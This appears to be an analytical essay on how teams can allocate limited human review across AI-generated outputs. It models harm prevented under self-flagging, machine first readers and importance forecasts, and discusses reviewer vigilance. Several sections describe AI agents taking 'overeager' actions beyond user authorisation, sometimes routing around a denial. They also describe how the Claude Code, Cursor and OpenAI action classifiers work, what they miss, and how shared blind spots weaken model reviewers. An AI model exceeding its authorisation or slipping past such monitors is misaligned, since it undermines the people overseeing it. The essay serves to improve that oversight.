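Suppose the model flags 60% of the critical outputs and 10% of the rest. That seems fairly selective, but the rest are so numerous that it produces 12 correct flags and 98 false ones. Reviewers can read 50 of the 110. If they choose at random, they will read 5.45 critical outputs and 44.55 others on average, which prevents

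5.45 × 4 + 44.55 × 0.04 = 23.6 units of harm

This is about the same as the weaker of the two risk scores, and well below the 33.7 units for the better one. The table shows how the result changes with the false-flag rate. In the first row, reviewers have time left over and use it to check randomly chosen unflagged outputs.

| Share of non-critical outputs flagged | Total flags | Critical outputs reviewed | Harm prevented |
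|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 | 12.2 | 50.1 |
| 5% | 61 | 9.8 | 41.0 |
| 10% | 110 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| 20% | 208 | 2.9 | 13.4 |

Cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 5% prevents about 17 more units. Raising the share of critical outputs flagged from 60% to 90%, with the false-flag rate still at 10%, prevents only 9 more. A team training a model to ask for review should therefore be careful about rewarding it just for asking more often.

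These figures assume that the model flags outputs because they are critical, which it may be unable to tell. It is better placed to flag outputs that it suspects are wrong. Suppose it flags 60% of the outputs that contain errors and 10% of those that don't, whether or not they are critical. It then raises 125 flags, and the 50 reviews cover 12 errors on average. This prevents 28.6 units, more than the flags for importance did. So the fourth view can work even if the model can't foresee which outputs will be important, provided that its doubts match its errors fairly well. The date bug would be a difficult case, because an agent that had never thought about the end of January would have had no doubts to report.

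Reviewers could also do better than choosing flags at random if each flag came with an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. They could start with the most urgent flags. In the best case, they would read all 12 correctly flagged critical outputs first and prevent 49.5 units. The model would then be supplying its own risk score, based on what it found while doing the work, and the weakest part of that score is again the estimate of harm.

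## Fifth view: let other models read everything first

On the fifth view, other models should read every output as soon as it appears, and people should review only the outputs those models flag. An agent that overlooked the end of January when writing a function can't report a doubt about it, but another model reading the function might flag that case.

AI models are now cheap enough to use for reading every output. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review changes to Django, a web framework. A review cost between 0.2 and 12 cents on average and typically took a minute or less. At those prices, reading all 1,000 outputs in the example would cost between $2 and $120.

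A first reader also doesn't need to predict which outputs will matter. It only has to detect that 31 January plus one month should not give 3 March, and it can do so before any other code relies on the function.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The best-documented first readers check an agent's actions. At first, Claude Code's default was to ask the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention after a while, which the company calls approval fatigue. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a model:

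1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later.
2. Other actions, such as most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that either allows or blocks each one. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If that answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
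4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It leaves out the tool results because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

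Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

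The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people protecting their own projects may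 be more careful, but they would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the system's classifier can open files to check what a script does before allowing the agent to run it. By Cursor's own figures, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Cursor doesn't report how often the classifier allows actions it should have blocked.

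OpenAI's version also leaves people very little to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 of which would previously have needed the user's approval. The reviewing model denied seven of these 720. The agent found another way in four cases, so only three reached the user. In a separate test, the reviewing model denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

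All three systems check whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the work is correct. Auto mode would have allowed the date function unread, because writing it only involved editing a file inside the project. Catching the bug would require a model that reviews the code itself, as one step of Meta's RADAR does.

### How many errors machine reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

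The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and people noticed only afterwards. Agents did considerably worse on one large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there depended on code outside the change.

Results vary a lot between agents and tests. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of known security flaws. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems tested, which used models from the GPT-5 family, caught only about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, caught 8.1%, even though model judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team therefore can't judge how many errors a reviewer misses by how sensible its comments look.

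A first reader also has to avoid flagging correct work. Yang and colleagues could not measure this because every change in their test had a bug. Shen and colleagues tested both catching wrong work and accepting correct work, using 55 wrong and 35 correct patches that had all passed a benchmark's standard tests. At the highest effort setting they tried, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones. The true detection rate may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong.

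There is less evidence on written analysis. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two models found 12.1% of them on average, and neither noticed when a paper stated a trend backwards. When the models had no access to a paper's figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway. Both models are much older than the best ones in the code tests, so these detection rates are weak evidence about current models. But the study shows that a model can write a plausible review while checking very little.

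### The first reader in the example

Suppose the first reader finds 70% of errors and falsely flags 5% of sound outputs. Of the week's 50 errors it flags 35, and of the 950 sound outputs it flags 47.5 on average. People can review 50 of these 82.5 outputs. If they choose at random, they prevent

149 × 0.7 × (50 ÷ 82.5) × 0.8 = 50.6 units of harm

Here 149 is the expected harm without any review, and 0.8 is the human detection rate. The result is well above the 33.7 units for the better risk score, even though the reader has no information about importance. It is below the 68 units for the gate.

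| Errors found | Sound outputs flagged | Total flags | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 54 | 77.3 |
| 70% | 5% | 82.5 | 50.6 |
| 55% | 6% | 84.5 | 38.8 |
| 70% | 10% | 130 | 32.1 |
| 35% | 5% | 65 | 32.1 |

The middle row uses the rates from Shen and colleagues' test. In the last two rows, doubling the false-flag rate reduces the harm prevented by the same amount as halving the detection rate. When there are more flags than people can review, the harm prevented depends only on the share of flags that are correct. A reader that finds twice as many errors but also raises twice as many false alarms therefore prevents no more harm.

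A good review agent would have a fair chance of finding the date function's bug, because it is visible in the twelve lines of code. But even if the agent flagged the function, there would be only 50 reviews for it and about 80 other flagged outputs, and a reviewer might reasonably rank a calendar page near the bottom.

### Why reviewers still struggle to keep up

In practice, AI review has not clearly reduced the load on people. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed survey answers from 2,590. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster.

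However, people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who hadn't. AI review didn't necessarily make things worse, since the interviews suggest that a heavy load leads people to try it. Without it, they might have been even further behind.

How developers used AI may explain more. Of those asked, 79% had used it to understand a change better, but only 13% had used it to decide which changes to prioritise. Under the fifth view, people save time by leaving most outputs unread, and few of these developers seem to have used AI for that. They also had reason to be cautious, since 54% said that AI comments failed to catch every important issue at least half the time. The survey is good evidence that adding AI comments to ordinary review is not enough, but it doesn't really test the fifth view.

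When asked what had helped most apart from AI review, 27% of developers named reviewing their own changes before submission in their top two, and 26% named giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. More than half had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 36% were assessing risk to decide how much attention a change needed. Newman and colleagues caution that these are opinions about what works, not measured effects.

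A machine reader works well before submission, when the author can deal with its flags before anyone else spends time on the change. In the example, if the author fixed all 35 flagged errors and broke nothing else, that would prevent 104 units of harm before human review began. But if the author is an agent that misunderstood the task, it may not be able to make the right correction.

Many companies use the same AI agents to write code and to review it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, though 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code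 review and has an interest in companies worrying about agents reviewing their own code.

### When the reader misses what the writer missed

The main objection to the fifth view is that a reader similar to the writer may miss the writer's errors. If both models learned from much the same text, they may both tend to treat all months as equally long. If this similarity halves the reader's detection rate in the example, from 70% to 35%, the 50 human reviews prevent 32.1 units of harm, slightly less than with the better risk score.

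People might not notice this for a long time, because they would never see the outputs that the reader passed. The team could use 5 of its 50 weekly reviews to check random unflagged outputs, but this would add about 5 units of harm a week. Over a year, the team would find about 3 errors in those 260 reviews if the reader's detection rate were 70%, and about 7 if it were 35%, which is barely enough of a difference to tell the two rates apart.

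Models tend to be wrong about the same things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. Correctness on the same questions had a correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families, so a vote among all 17 was worth fewer than three independent votes.

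Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for all models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that how often two models give the same wrong answer depends partly on how likely models in general are to give that answer. These studies also measure mistakes in answering questions rather than reviewing answers, and a model may spot an error in another model's work that it would have made itself.

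*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly, using 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a model from another developer raised this to 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, 52.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them.

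These figures suggest, very roughly, that one review by the original model found a third of the errors. A second review by the same model found only about 15% of the errors the first had missed, while a review by the other model found about 36%. That supports the worry about shared blind spots. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer and not from combining different models. The errors were also planted, so the test doesn't show how well a model finds its own mistakes.

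#### Changing the reader

The easiest remedy is to start a new session. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models judged their own work more leniently when it appeared earlier in the same conversation than when a user presented the same work in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed an attacker's instructions. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A new session removes this leniency, but not any blind spots that come from training.

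A reader from a different model family may help with those, if it is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another review and rewrite them without running any code.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
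| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it fixed 26 and broke 5, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. So a reviewer from another model family can make good work worse if nobody checks its corrections. GPT-5.5 also improved its own solutions considerably, so a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work.

Another option is to tell the reading model to look for faults. When Alharbi explicitly told the models to check the papers' claims against their results and figures, they found 22.2% of the errors, up from 12.1%. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that more elaborate prompts can lead models to reject more correct code, which could cancel the gain if people can't review all the flags. Running the model at higher effort may work better. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 33% of Shen and colleagues' wrong patches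 at low effort and 55% at high effort, and it rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones at each setting.

A team could also add a second reader and use agreement to decide what people see first. Suppose two readers each find 70% of errors and falsely flag 5% of sound outputs, independently of each other. If people review a random 50 of the outputs that either reader flags, they prevent only 39.3 units of harm, because there are nearly twice as many false flags as with one reader. If they review the outputs that both readers flag before the others, they prevent 68.8. If the two readers always agree, the second adds nothing, and the figure stays at 50.6, the same as with one reader. Real pairs of models should fall between full independence and full agreement.

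#### Replacing opinion with tests and proofs

Tests avoid part of the problem, because running a function on 31 January gives the same result whatever the reader believes about dates. Review agents could probably run more tests. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

But somebody has to choose the tests, and an agent that overlooked the end of January when it wrote the function may also leave it out of the tests. Even tests that people have checked can miss many errors. On a widely used benchmark of programming tasks, Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 patches that passed the official tests, and 18.6% of them failed a stricter set. Stricter tests can also reject good work by requiring something that nobody asked for.

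A formal proof covers every possible input. A person or model writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and proof-checking software confirms that the program always meets it. If the specification for the date function required the result to fall in the following calendar month, no proof could succeed, because 3 March is not in February. If it required only a valid date later than the original, 3 March would satisfy it. People would still need to review the specification, though it may be much shorter than the code.

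## Can importance be seen early?

A machine reader might flag the date function within a minute of its creation, but someone would still have to decide whether a calendar bug deserves one of the week's 50 reviews, which depends on how much the function will matter. People who score outputs as soon as they appear assume that importance can be seen early, while people who sample at random or wait until something uses the output assume that it mostly can't. AI outputs have too short a history to show who is right, but software packages, scientific papers and songs have longer ones.

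### How concentrated dependence is

Programmers share JavaScript code as packages through npm, an online registry. Packages use other packages, which use others in turn, so one fault can spread a long way. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped these links for 676,539 packages up to April 2018. It defines a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The average reach was about 230, but the top five packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others. Only about 24,500 packages, or 3.6%, reached ten or more. Together, 20 package maintainers could affect more than half of npm.

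This concentration helps reviewers who know which packages are most depended on. The average package relied on about 80 others. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting the 1,500 most depended-on packages, about 0.2% of the total, would leave about a tenth of those dependencies unvetted. But such a list contains packages that already have many users, and it goes out of date. About 9,500 packages reached ten or more others in 2015, so a list of those would have left out at least 15,000 that did so three years later.

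The reach of known flaws is just as uneven. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging tool, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Google (2021) found that the flaw affected over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of Maven Central, the main Java registry. Its first count, 35,863 packages or more than 8%, had included a part of Log4j that turned out to be unaffected. The average security advisory for the registry affected 2% of packages and the median less than 0.1%, so a few flaws account for most of the exposure.

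Counting direct users can badly understate importance. Only about 7,000 of the packages in Google's first count used Log4j directly. In *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor*, Pfeiffer gives a more extreme case from the same registry, a testing component called hamcrest-core. Directly, 1,038 packages depended on it, but 34% of the registry's packages depended on it within three steps.

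A critical component can also be very simple. Left-pad is an 11-line function that adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a chosen length. In March 2016, its author withdrew it and 272 other packages from npm after a dispute over a package name. npm reported hundreds of failures a minute and a disruption of two and a half hours. React Native and Babel, two widely used programming tools, were among the projects affected, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016). According to an article carried by JavaScript Weekly, left-pad had been installed 2,550,569 times in the previous month, mostly through a package that adds line numbers to text.

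npm's dependency records would have shown this the day before the removal, though nobody could have predicted it from the 11 lines. Afterwards, npm planned to make it harder to withdraw a version if that would break other packages. This requires checking for dependents just before a risky action, much as the third view recommends.

### The OpenSSF Criticality Score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a Criticality Score that rates open-source projects from 0 to 1, so that the most important ones can get help with security. The programmer Rob Pike devised the formula:

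score = (1 ÷ Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) ÷ log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

Here Sᵢ is the project's value on input i, αᵢ is the weight of that input, and Tᵢ is the threshold above which a higher value adds nothing. Because of the logarithms, going from 1 contributor to 10 raises the score much more than going from 1,001 to 1,010.

The table takes the default inputs from the documentation for the Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score* and applies them to two invented projects. One is new, and the other is a small tool that many projects use but that nobody has changed since its author published it five years ago.

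| Input | Weight | Threshold | New project | Old tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since creation | 1 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Commits per week, last year | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Releases, last year | 0.5 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues closed, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
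| Issues updated, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Comments per issue, last 90 days | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Score | | | 0.065 | 0.26 |

For the new project, the contributor adds 2 × log 2 ÷ log 5,001 = 0.163, the organisation adds log 2 ÷ log 11 = 0.289, and the weekly commit adds log 2 ÷ log 1,001 = 0.100. The total is 0.552, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 8.5, gives 0.065.

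The old tool scores only 0.26 despite 100,000 mentions, which the score uses as a proxy for the number of dependents. Its age and inactivity cancel out, and it has almost no other activity to count. Kubernetes, a large and busy system for running software, scores 0.99. Naveen (2023) warns in *Understanding and Applying the OpenSSF Criticality Score in Open Source Projects* that the score mainly measures activity, so a quiet project that many others depend on can score low. Pfeiffer compared the score with PageRank, which measures how central a package is in the network of dependencies, and found almost no correlation (0.03) across 92 projects. All 92 were already among the most central in their registries, which would weaken any correlation, but the result is still poor for a measure of criticality.

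Better dependency data could correct much of this for established projects, but it would not help with new outputs, because the score measures dependence and activity that already exist. If a team applied the formula to the 1,000 outputs in the example on the day they appeared, nearly all would score close to zero, including the 20 critical ones.

### Forecasting from an early record

Predicting importance means estimating use that has not happened yet. Researchers have tried this for scientific papers, with citations as the measure of use. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined three ideas: papers with many citations attract more, a paper's novelty fades, and some papers appeal to other scientists more than others do. Their formula is

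citations after t years = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1)

The constant m is 30, roughly the number of references in a new paper. Each paper has its own values of λ (its appeal relative to other papers), μ (how soon its citations peak) and σ (how slowly they decline). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, so the paper's lifetime citations approach 30 × (e^λ − 1). That is about 52 citations when λ is 1 and 192 when λ is 2, so a modest error in λ causes a large error in the forecast.

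Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the formula to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Twenty-five years later, 93.5% of the papers had citation counts within the predicted range. But Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) and got implausible values, with enormous errors, for 14.75% of papers. They also found the forecasts less accurate overall than the early citation count alone. The original team's *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) attributes the errors to overfitting, which standard methods can prevent, and maintains that the model beats the early count even without those methods. Guo and Suo (2014) argued that the derivation contains a mistake, though a formula can fit data well even if its derivation is wrong.

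*Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) tested the model on 50 years of citations to 4,669 physics papers, grouped by how their citations had built up. The model worked well for the two groups that gathered citations earliest, about 72% of the papers. It failed for the slowest group, which was 8% of the sample but, by the paper's figures, contained about half of the most-cited tenth. Two years after publication, these papers had no more citations than the others. Even with ten years of data, the model's 50-year forecasts for them were off by about 40% on average.

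Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that the papers with the greatest lasting impact seem the hardest to recognise early. Their model also cannot foresee what they call "second acts". For example, citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks took off four decades after publication, when network science emerged. The date function also had a second act, when a billing developer found it. A forecast based on its first seven months, when one calendar page used it, would have been low.

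### Forecasting with no record

A new output doesn't have even a short record, so studies that predict citations on the day of publication are more relevant. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trains a model that uses only a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by citations five years later. This shows that there are early signs of later citations, but a correlation across all papers doesn't measure how many of the top 2% the model would find, which matters more to a team that can review only 5% of its outputs.

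*LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) used two million papers and also gave its model their references, authors and venues, but excluded information that became available only after publication. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, the model's typical error was a factor of about 1.8 after one year and 2.2 after five. For papers from later years than any in the training data, the factors were 1.9 and 2.4. General language models without special training did far worse, much as Meta found with its risk models.

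Cao and colleagues also changed one fact at a time for 20 computer science papers. Changing the venue shifted the predictions most, while changing the authors shifted them much less. A paper's venue is like the part of a codebase that a change affects, because both are known at the start and help determine who will come across the work. Importance is easier to forecast for papers than for code in one respect, though, because a paper's abstract explains why the work might matter to others. An agent that writes a calendar helper has no reason to explain why it might be useful for billing.

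Language models can also pick out some papers that later prove useful in technology. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) tested three models on 107,615 biotechnology papers and found that they did better than chance at identifying those that patents later cited heavily. Results differed substantially between fields. The papers date from 1980 to 2015, so the models' training data may have included information about which ones succeeded. The models would not have that advantage with an output written today.

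### When the same songs had different fates

Better data might improve these forecasts, but some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much success depends on chance. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen, which gave a measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate groups, where participants could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

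All eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Listing the songs in order of popularity made success more unequal and harder to predict. Since the groups differed only by chance, knowing more about the songs could not have removed the uncertainty about which ones would become hits.

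Code can gain users in a similar way. A developer who finds three functions for adding months may choose the one that other teams already use, which makes the next developer more likely to choose it too. If so, nobody could have predicted on the first day which of the three would become critical. The experiment probably overstates this problem for AI outputs as a whole, because the songs competed on equal terms, while a change to a payment system matters regardless of how much attention it gets.

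An organisation can also influence what becomes popular. In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants saw download counts that the researchers had inverted, and most songs' real popularity came to match the false counts. Listing reviewed functions first in a codebase might likewise steer developers towards them. The team would then need to predict less, because developers would more often use code that somebody had already read.

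### What people can know at the start

People can usually tell something about a new output's importance from the file it changes, the permissions the code has and the task it is for. Code that can move money or delete records is important from its first day. Risk scores such as Meta's can use facts like these.

Three other sources of importance appear later:

- Reuse, as when thousands of projects came to depend on left-pad.
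- A change of purpose, as when the date function moved from a calendar to billing.
- Combination with other outputs. Rounding each price to the nearest dollar does no harm on a chart, but it can if another program adds up a million of the rounded prices to produce an invoice.

A team can limit the first two by restricting who may use an output. If the date function had been private to the calendar, the billing developer would have had to ask for access or write a new one. For everything else, dependency tracking can detect a new use when it begins, which a score assigned at the start cannot do.

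How well the first view can work therefore depends on how many critical outputs can be recognised from their position. Suppose a score in the example finds all of those outputs, and reviewers choose the remaining outputs at random.

| Critical outputs recognisable at the start, out of 20 | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 43.2 |
| 15 | 62.1 |
| 20 | 81.2 |

The score could match the 68 units that the gate prevents only if at least 17 of the 20 were recognisable. If only 5 were, even a perfect reading of the available signs would prevent fewer units than the better risk score, which prevents 33.7 by finding 8.

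### The Moonwell pricing error

An incident in February 2026 shows how much a change's position in a system can, by itself, reveal about its importance. Moonwell is a blockchain lending service. Borrowers put up cryptocurrency as security, and others can seize it if its value falls too low. A component called a price oracle supplies that value. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that a Moonwell developer and Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote a change that made the oracle price a token called cbETH at $1.12. The market price was around $2,200, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

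Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) explains that the code left out one multiplication. It used the price of cbETH in ether, another cryptocurrency, without multiplying it by the price of ether in dollars. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH to people and bots that exploited the error, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt.

The mistake was small, but its potential for harm was clear when the developer and Claude made it. The change set the price of assets that secured loans, and another pricing error had cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million in November 2025. A score based partly on earlier incidents would probably have ranked the change near the top, and a reviewer could have compared $1.12 with the market price in seconds. Knowing who wrote the change would have helped less, since the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

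This case supports scoring outputs as soon as they are produced, but it is very different from the date function, which became important through later reuse. Incidents like Moonwell's are also easier to document. The harm could be traced directly to a recent change with a named AI co-author, while someone investigating the missing February bills would have to trace the fault through the billing code to a calendar helper written seven months earlier. Importance is therefore probably visible at the start less often than public incidents suggest.

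### A test with logged predictions

A team could find out how early importance shows in its own work by recording predictions when outputs appear and checking them a year later:

1. For each new output, save its risk score, a forecast of how many later outputs will use it, and the facts available at the time, such as the file and permissions. Nobody may edit these entries afterwards.
2. Record which outputs people review and correct, because a correction can prevent the incident that would have confirmed a prediction.
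3. After one, three, six and twelve months, count the new dependents, both direct and indirect, and record any gates the output has reached and any incidents it has caused.
4. Calculate what share of the outputs that proved critical were in the top 5% by score on the first day.

Counting new dependents separately from existing ones avoids a mistake that *On the predictability of future impact in science* (2013) found in forecasts of scientists' careers. Those forecasts looked more accurate than they were because they predicted cumulative totals, which can never fall. Similarly, a function with 100 dependents today will still have had at least 100 by next year, so a forecast of the total could look accurate even if it predicted new dependents poorly.

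Measuring dependence would test the score much sooner than counting incidents. Ten weeks of logging in the example would include about 200 critical outputs but only about 10 critical errors. If the score placed 40% of the 200 in its top 5%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the score from a random choice. Checking that heavily used outputs are the ones that cause harm would still require incidents, and collecting enough of them could take years.

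A result near 85% would favour scoring outputs at once, while a result near 5% would mean that the score was no better than chance. For results in between, the team could use the later counts to decide how long to wait. For instance, if most of the outputs that were critical after a year already had unusually many dependents after one month, the team could wait a month before choosing what to review, provided that few of those outputs did serious harm in that time.

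## How much do human reviewers catch as the load grows?

Knowing which outputs matter is of little use if reviewers miss the errors in them. The example assumes that careful review finds 80% of errors, and the harm prevented is proportional to that rate. If reviewers found only 40%, the gate would prevent 34 units of harm instead of 68, about as much as the better risk score would prevent with careful reviewers. Many deployed systems depend heavily on the detection rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the work.

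### Attention during a long watch

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. A hand moved around a blank clock face in regular steps, and observers had to notice its occasional double jumps, which came about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Over a two-hour watch, detections dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly.

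Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about what causes it. Observers may become worse at telling a double jump from a single one. They may also become more cautious, so that they need stronger evidence before they report anything, or they may stop watching for a while. Signal detection theory separates the first two explanations by counting false alarms as well as detections:

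d′ = z(share of errors reported) − z(share of sound outputs reported)

Here d′ is the observer's sensitivity, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who objects to 80% of the outputs that contain errors and 12% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 2. If the reviewer becomes more cautious and objects to only 2% of sound outputs, the same d′ implies that they catch just under half of the errors, even though they can tell good work from bad as well as before.

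*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments on this question. In one, people had to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. Their sensitivity seemed to fall over time, but most of the other words were so easy to reject that false alarms were already near zero and could not fall further. When the experimenters added the names of other creatures and compared responses to those names with responses to the targets, they found that only caution had increased. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task. Hemmerich and colleagues report that some recent studies point to caution and lapses of attention as the more reliable causes.

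Reviewing code differs from watching a clock because the code stays on the screen, the reviewer sets the pace, and finding an error often takes reasoning. Mackworth's half-hour is therefore a poor guide to how long a code reviewer can work well. The distinction between sensitivity and caution applies better to code review, because a reviewer who has approved 40 sound changes in a row may well need a stronger reason to object to the next one.

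### When errors are rare

When errors are rare, people can miss a larger share of them. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, observers detected a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to report a larger disk.

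Rarity may also help explain why detections fall over time. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation: observers expect too many targets at first, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. A new reviewer may likewise start suspicious and relax after a few weeks of seeing mostly sound outputs.

Reviewers would see very different proportions of bad work under the five views. With random selection, 5% of the outputs they read contain an error. With the first reader that finds 70% of errors and falsely flags 5% of sound outputs, the figure is 35 out of 82.5, or 42%. If the result with the disks applies to review, reviewers would find a larger share of the errors in the flagged outputs, an advantage of the fifth view that the example leaves out. They might also reject more sound work.

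Missed errors also make a clean sample weaker evidence of a low error rate. Fifty reviews that find no errors put the error rate below about 6% if reviewers notice every error, but only below about 10% if they notice 60% of errors.

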